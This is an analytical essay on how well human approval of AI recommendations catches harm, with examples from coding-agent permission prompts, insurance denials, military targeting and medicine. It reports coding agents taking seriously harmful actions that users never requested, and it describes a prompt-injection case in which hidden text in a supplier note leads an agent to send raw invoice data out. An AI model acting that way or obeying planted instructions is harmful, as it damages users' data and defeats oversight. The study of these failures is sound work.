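A coding agent is a model that writes and changes software by running commands on a computer. It acts as an adviser when a programmer must approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

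Claude Code's users approve 97% of all prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how often users approve dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer could approve 99.9% of prompts. A careless reviewer who rejected 3% at random would have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, but would stop only 3% of the dangerous commands.

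To measure how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. 143 testers stopped it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

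Habit or fatigue would produce such a drop, but differences between the testers may account for some of it. Each tester saw one planted command, so the result compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Testers who click through prompts without reading them may reach the fiftieth sooner than testers who read them. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the command's position or how many testers were in each group.

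The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a destructive command. Programmers protecting their own work might be more careful. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than a programmer would normally be. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular workplace.

Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low catch rate, since it was justifying a new default with fewer approval prompts. An independent team should repeat the study. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look like strong protection against a clearly dangerous command.

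Manual approval can also fail outside experiments. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, would count as serious. The figure doesn't measure how often such harm happens in general, because it covers only flagged sessions.

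### Permissions that stop the questions

People who tire of approval prompts can also turn them off. Claude Code lets users write "allow-rules", which let it run a kind of command without asking again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written one for shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

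These rules can be much broader than they look. An agent with permission to run Python can write a program that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for tools like Python that are nearly as broad. It's unclear whether those are percentages of all users or only of users who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission in the first case, and about half did in the second.

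An automatic approval rule changes the model from adviser to decision-maker for every command it covers. The programmer makes this change with a click, perhaps without the employer knowing. A loan officer could do much the same by setting the bank's software to accept every recommendation to refuse a loan below €5,000. The bank might still describe its process as human-approved, though no person would see most of the small loan applications.

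### Approving a plan instead of each command

Users rejected plans about 13 times as often as individual commands. This may be because people think harder about a few large choices than about many small ones. A plan also describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which a programmer may find easier to judge than a line of code. That would favour asking for approval less often, and only for decisions with larger consequences.

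The contrast doesn't show that people catch more harm in plans, though. A programmer can reject a safe plan because it would take too long or use the wrong design. Somebody could reject 39% of plans for reasons like these and still miss a step that deletes customer records. Most commands leave much less room for that kind of disagreement.

A safe plan can also lead to an unsafe command. For example, a person might approve the plan "Remove the old test data", and the agent might then delete data from the wrong database. Letting the agent do anything that seems to follow from an approved plan would therefore be risky. It might be better for the agent to ask for approval of the plan, and again before any step that is hard to undo. To test this, researchers could put the same harmful step in a plan for some people and in a command for others, then compare how often each group catches it.

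### Showing what an approval would do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to stop it.

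The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. The agent always acted as an adviser. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
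| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence statement for the invoices covered where the attachment came from (raw invoice data) and who would receive it (the auditor), but not whether this broke the user's restriction.

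Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the consequence statement is less certain. The last two screens contained the same facts, and after statistical adjustment the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement also didn't help with violations that depended on several connected steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

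The study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. Twelve decisions are too few for much of a habit to form, and people have good reason to stay alert when half the requests are harmful. The consequence screen also took about 17 seconds longer than the short description. Over 200 approvals, that would add nearly an hour, so people may skim the new screen too, or turn it off.

The statements in the study were also accurate, but in practice software would have to produce them. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of the steps that broke a restriction. A reviewer who had come to trust the statements might be especially likely to approve the steps the software missed.

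### Insurance claims signed in batches

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company would cover for those diagnoses. When the two didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off. The reporters found that doctors could sign these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

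At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can weigh a patient's medical history that quickly, so a doctor's signature could add very little to the software's recommendation. The EU court that ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores might well have treated this as an automated decision.

Cigna objected that the system checked common, low-cost procedures, helped pay doctors faster, and operated after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. Patients could still face a bill. The reported speed also isn't enough to calculate what share of wrong denials the doctors caught, because that would require knowing how many of the recommended denials were wrong. The software was simpler than a language model, but the doctors had the same task the loan officer would have if the bank added an "approve all" button.

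### The pace of targeting in Iran

The same concern is much more serious when the recommendation is to bomb something. The American military uses software called the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and plan strikes. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, image-recognition models mark possible targets in drone and satellite pictures. A user can then choose a target, compare available weapons and order the strike from one screen. Maven also uses language models, including Claude, for tasks such as searching and summarising documents.

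Maven's official role is to advise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, as saying in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot.

Maven's speed is fairly well documented. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says that was ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the later pace at 300 to 500 targets a day, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* counts more than 13,000 in 38 days. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven and a related data system had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

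None of these figures measures how long a person spent reviewing a target. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. Fifty reviewers working 12 hours each could spend 36 minutes on every target, while five could spend less than four minutes. The number of reviewers isn't public. "Seconds" could also refer to moving data between systems. Elsewhere in the statement, Stanley describes a reduction "from weeks to hours" in the time needed to coordinate targeting.

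In an earlier exercise, in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 people. Staffing fell about a hundredfold, but the time spent on careful review may have fallen by less. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project behind Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend about 3% of their time analysing data and the rest collecting it. If that was true of the unit in Iraq, its analysis took the equivalent of about 60 full-time staff. Even if Maven did all the collecting, 20 people would have only a third as much time for analysis.

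Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, worries about the time available for reviewing targets. He calls it "exceedingly small" in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), but doesn't give a figure.

It is unclear whether rushed approval contributed to the campaign's worst known mistake. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human analysts had missed signs of the school, and that the site had probably been on a target list compiled long before the war. O'Connor cites other reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon hadn't published its findings.

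If Albergotti's account is right, a longer look might not have saved the school, because reviewers who saw only outdated information would have had little reason to object. They would have needed a recent satellite image to compare with an old one, or a search for what else was at the address.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli system, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source described the human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) excerpts the investigation.

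The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that analysts had to examine targets independently and verify that they met the relevant legal definitions, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls the two accounts "partially consonant". They differ mainly on how much checking took place after Lavender had compiled the information.

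Kahn and colleagues go further, calling the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". They say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept, and they cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. But that investigation also reported a soldier's claim that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, so it doesn't clearly refute +972's account.

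Both accounts could be partly true. A military can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The public evidence, mainly anonymous sources and official denials, can't establish how common each practice was.

Arguing about how many seconds an officer spends on each name can also distract from the earlier choice of a confidence level. A commander who lowers that level may add thousands of people to the list at once, much as one allow-rule can permit thousands of commands. If an officer then has to review each name quickly, the commander's choice may matter more than any individual approval. It deserves at least as much scrutiny, including an estimate of how many civilians the new level would wrongly add to the list.

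### Giving people fewer items to approve

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer items, for example by letting the model approve loans outright and sending the officer only the refusals. If the model recommends refusing 60 of the morning's 300 applicants, the officer has four minutes per file instead of 48 seconds, but nobody will stop a wrong approval among the other 240. The bank has to judge whether better checks on refusals are worth leaving approvals unchecked. It should choose which files the officer reviews by the harm a mistake could do, because choosing by what annoys the officer most would repeat the problem with allow-rules.

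Hiring more reviewers, or limiting how many files each person may approve in an hour, would keep a person in charge of all 300 files. Either would give up some of the savings that made the model attractive. A limit would also have to stay in place during busy periods, when managers are most tempted to lift it. Standing permissions could at least expire after a day, so that one granted impatiently doesn't last for months.

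Checking outcomes afterwards can reveal problems that don't show on the approval screen. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. The bank could have a second officer reread a random sample of the morning's files without time pressure and contact any customers it wrongly refused. A later check can't undo an air strike, but it can prevent the same mistake in the next list.

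The bank's reliance drills should also cover the whole shift, with errors placed at random so that the same officers face them both early and late. A drill that covers only the first ten files of the day may measure officers' attention only while they are fresh. If officers catch 60% of the errors in the first hour and 20% in the fourth, a longer lunch break or a shorter queue may help more than another training course.

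## Calculating whether human approval lowers the risk

A loan officer who catches one in four wrongful refusals helps the bank's customers only if the model's recommendations aren't much worse than the decisions it would make alone. A short formula uses a few rates to calculate how good the recommendations have to be.

### The formula

Let d be the share of cases in which the model makes a harmful choice as decision-maker. The adviser role needs four more rates:

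- r is the share of cases in which the model's recommendation is harmful.
- a is the acceptance rate.
- b is the chance that the person turns a good recommendation into a harmful outcome.
- c is the chance that a person who rejects a harmful recommendation makes another harmful choice instead.

| How harm happens in the adviser role | Share of all cases |
| --- | --- |
| The person approves a harmful recommendation | r × a |
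| The person rejects it but makes another harmful choice | r × (1 − a) × c |
| The person overrules a good recommendation and causes harm | (1 − r) × b |

Adding the three rows gives the total:

advisory harm = r·a + r(1 − a)c + (1 − r)b

Human approval lowers the risk if this total is less than d.

When a loan officer can only approve or refuse, c (the share of rejected errors that the human replaces with another error) is zero, because an officer who rejects a wrongful refusal can only approve the loan. A doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another. If a doctor accepts half of a model's wrong diagnoses and replaces 40% of the rest with a different wrong diagnosis, patients still get a wrong diagnosis in 70% of the cases the model got wrong.

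With b and c both at zero, approval helps only while r·a < d, or

r/d < 1/a

In the bank example, the model wrongly refused 4% of applicants as decision-maker and wrongly recommended refusing 6% as adviser, so r/d was 1.5. The officer accepted 75% of the wrong recommendations to refuse, which puts the limit for r/d at 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33. Because r/d was above this limit, the officer overruled too few of those recommendations to make up for the model's higher error rate as adviser.

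Real acceptance rates give very different limits.

| Where the acceptance rate comes from | a | Approval helps while r/d is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cadets who switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice | 8.3% | 12 |
| Emissions figures with mixed-up or invented digits | 18% | 5.6 |
| The same cadets, counting everyone who ended up agreeing with wrong advice (rough estimate) | 31% | 3.2 |
| Emissions figures that broke the reporting rules | 69% | 1.4 |
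| Testers shown a dangerous command by a coding agent | 86.4% | 1.16 |

These rates come from different people doing different tasks, so they only illustrate the range. At the top of that range, human approval would still lower the risk even if the model's advice were almost twelve times as likely to be harmful as its own decisions. At the bottom, approval stops lowering the risk once advice is about 16% more likely to be harmful.

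A change that small would be very hard to detect. If the model makes harmful choices in 1% of cases, a 16% increase raises the rate to 1.16%. Detecting that increase would take more than 65,000 runs per role, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two roles. If an organisation's reviewers are inattentive, a role effect too small to measure in practice could cancel the whole benefit of approval.

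### The cost of overruling good advice

A person who can overrule the model can also cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm, one of which also reduces the risks that human intervention adds. Those added risks are b in the formula, and even a tiny b can matter because most recommendations are good.

Take a model that is equally reliable in both roles, with d = r = 1%, and a reviewer who accepts 86.4% of harmful recommendations. Among 10,000 cases, 100 recommendations are harmful and the reviewer stops about 14 of them. The other 9,900 are good. If the reviewer turns just 14 of those into harmful outcomes, the benefit is gone:

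b = 0.01 × 0.136 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.14%

That is about one mistake in every 730 good recommendations. The limit gets stricter as the model improves. If harmful recommendations fell to 0.1%, the reviewer could make only about one mistake in every 7,300.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, provide data that show this drawback. They paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They used the results to calculate how often people would be right for any given estimate, then applied this to the estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4o, whose estimates the participants had seen.

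On its own, Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly. If people saw its estimate and always made the final choice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, increasing errors by a quarter, from 13.6% to 17.0%. This would happen if, for example, people corrected half of Sol's errors but overturned about 12% of its correct answers.

This prediction assumes that people would treat Sol's estimates as they treated GPT-4o's. Participants also saw a probability rather than a recommendation to approve or reject. But the same method predicted accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points in all five arrangements that Agarwal and colleagues tested in a second experiment.

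People's main mistake was trusting themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points in the original experiment, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The testers who approved dangerous commands had the opposite problem, perhaps because people checking a fact usually have a strong opinion about it, but few have one about a line of shell code.

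### When a person and a model do better together

Teams of people and AI usually outperform people working alone, and vendors often advertise this comparison. For a bank that could let the model decide, the relevant comparison is between the team and the model alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the figures in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. Human-AI teams scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was better alone, adding the AI raised the score by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding the person lowered it by 0.54.

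Most of those AI systems predated language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for nearly all the searching and data extraction. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. Some of that gap may be statistical, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the better partner's performance. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

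Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but it is a reason to doubt that having one person recheck everything is the best way to combine the two.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that the original experiments were designed with too little attention to how people learn, which made the average result look worse than necessary. People who get feedback might learn when to disagree with a model. But a bank officer who turns down a good customer may never find out that the customer repaid another lender in full.

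An officer's help also depends on making different mistakes from the model. Suppose the officer, working alone, gets 100 files in 1,000 wrong and the model gets 40 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the officer would correctly decide 36 of the 40 files the model gets wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, that falls to about 18, because both can be misled by the same bank statement. Those correct decisions help only if the officer can tell which files the model got wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, an officer who always preferred their own judgement would fix 36 errors and add 96 new ones.

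In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a limit on this correlation. Above the limit, no way of weighing the two answers by confidence can beat the better partner. Their simple formula for the limit applies only when both partners do little better than guessing, and the paper contradicts itself about what happens at higher accuracy. The general result, that a higher correlation makes it harder for the team to beat its better partner, is therefore more useful than the exact limit.

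Shared evidence causes a further problem even if everyone reads it correctly. The officer sees the electrician's two missed payments and becomes doubtful. Then the model recommends refusal, largely because of the same two payments, and the officer treats this as a second reason to refuse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this double-counting mathematically. When the person and the AI know mostly different things, advice helps until the AI is good enough to do better alone. When their knowledge overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to hide its advice. When the overlap is large, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

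In this theory, a strong enough AI always ends up deciding alone, but only because people never get better at using it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) suggests training the AI to supply information the person lacks. The bank's model might help more by reporting that the electrician's income dips every February than by repeating that she missed two payments.

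### Sending only some cases to a person

If an officer improves decisions on some files and worsens them on others, the bank could try to send the officer only the files where they help. The usual method is to let the model decide when its confidence is high and refer the rest to the officer.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Human raters and an AI fact-checker judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the runs agreed, a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Referring only those sentences to the human raters raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

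Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and reasoning. Showing them only its search results and evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but this stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports much less success with GPT-5-mini on harder material, including science questions, long documents and attempts at deception.

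| Study and model | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy with referral | Share sent to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues, AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 89.3% | 15% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 69.3% | About 1–7% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o (estimate) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol (estimate) | 86.4% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

In Xu and colleagues' test, the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so referring items to humans could have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. The actual gain was 0.4 points, which is too small for a study of that size to distinguish from zero. Referral helped so little because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong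 ones. Experts might have raised accuracy more than these lay raters did.

Referring cases to a person only when the model's confidence is low has a serious safety weakness. It works when a model is unsure about an irregular income, but not when a model confidently mistakes a real target for a simulated one. High-stakes actions therefore need a rule that sends them to a person, or to a separate check, however confident the model is.

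Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. A bank choosing between models should test both how often each one is right and how well its confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones.

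The reviewers' reliability also matters. *READY or Not* (2026), the study behind that comparison, assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time, so no amount of referral could raise the whole system's success rate above 90%.

Specialists may be better at some referred cases, but it's less clear what information they should be shown. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who were no more accurate on average with AI help, although the AI alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure. Uncertain AI advice made them less accurate. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting the AI read the scans it is confident about and showing its advice on the others only when the doctor is unsure. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's estimate on referred cases made almost no difference.

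The bank could also refer only part of a file to a human. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using reviews of 3,408 research papers. They divided the reviews into ten aspects, such as originality and rigour. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects, combined with a model's scores on all ten, predicted a paper's overall rating nearly as well as human judgements on all ten. A language model had extracted those human judgements from finished reviews, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

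The rule for choosing which aspects a person judges is useful elsewhere. The person should judge those that affect the outcome but that the model fails to track. If the bank's model scores every applicant with an irregular income ten points too low, software can add the ten points back. If it gives all self-employed applicants the same score, the officer should look at their income.

### Harms that don't count equally

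The formula weights all harms equally. That may be tolerable for a loan, but it can give the wrong answer when a rare mistake is very harmful.

Suppose a coding agent proposes one dangerous command in every 10,000, and a programmer stops 13.6% of the dangerous commands and wrongly rejects 3% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 commands, that means about 300 pointless interruptions for roughly a one-in-seven chance of stopping the dangerous one. Approval can still be worthwhile if the disaster would be expensive enough. If it would cost €100,000, each pointless interruption costs €5, and the programmer takes 15 seconds to read each command at €40 an hour, approval saves an average of €1.36 per command and costs about €0.32.

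This is the best argument for keeping even a mediocre reviewer, but it depends on the size of the disaster. If the disaster would cost only €10,000, the same reviewer would cost more than they save. The argument also compares the reviewer with no check at all. If software could catch most of the same commands for less, the programmer's approval would be worthwhile only if catching the few commands the software missed saved more than the approval cost.

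The benefit of human approval also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. Approval beforehand matters less for a loan refusal, which the bank can correct later, than for an air strike.

The formula also gives only the harm per decision, but approval can change how many decisions an organisation makes. If approval halves the harm rate but makes managers comfortable making three times as many decisions, total harm rises by half. A fair account would include the benefits of the extra decisions, which could be large for loans.

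Rejecting recommendations can improve later ones. If officers keep overturning refusals of self-employed applicants, the bank learns that the model is misapplying a rule and can fix it, which lowers r. A model with full authority generates no such record unless somebody audits it. But the record omits any errors the officers miss, and if the bank retrains its model on their approvals, the model will learn to repeat those errors.

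Partial checking can't replace fixing the model. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated a market in which a platform and its sellers had learned to exploit shoppers' AI agents. When shoppers ignored the agent 10% to 20% of the time and picked the best product themselves, the harm fell by only 9% to 20%. When they did so 50% of the time, it fell by 59%. The simulated shoppers made no mistakes of their own, so real shoppers would probably do worse.

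### Whether doctors should sign

The public argument over whether human approval lowers risk is most developed in medicine. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA that keeping doctors in charge of AI will soon make some care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In a 2023 trial, patients who adjusted their insulin with an AI's help reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. The JAMA essay also relies on the finding that adding a person to a stronger AI tends to lower performance.

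The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, although the insulin trial involved real patients. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always make patients healthier. He points to a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial only tested AI as support for clinicians, so it doesn't show how an AI would have done alone.

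A review of clinicians working with language models also only partly supports Emanuel's side. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that teams did not always outperform the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Doctors can use information the model never receives, such as how a patient looks on walking in. They also seem to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because one side often got right what the other got wrong. The study used written cases, and it combined several opinions rather than asking one busy doctor to approve an answer already on the screen. Its results suggest that a hospital may gain more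 from a doctor's independent opinion than from a doctor's approval of the model's answer.

The other reason to want human approval is responsibility. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop." *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* states that an AI system "cannot bear responsibility", and epocrates notes that medical regulation and liability assume a supervising human. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs someone who must explain it and can be made to pay.

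A signature is a poor basis for blame if the person signing had no real chance to notice the mistake. An officer with 48 seconds per file would be blamed for errors that were almost inevitable at the pace the manager set. Approval can then let everyone avoid blame, because the manager can point to the officer's signature and the officer can point to the model's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that approval prompts also blur the distinction between user and overseer. For example, a programmer who wants the job finished is also the person who is supposed to stop it.

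The bank could make a named manager responsible for the model's overall error rate and give that manager the power to switch the model off. It could also let refused customers appeal to an officer who has an hour to review each file. These measures would preserve accountability without requiring someone to sign every letter. They wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a person to take part in the original decision, and an appeal can do little once someone has lost their home or died.
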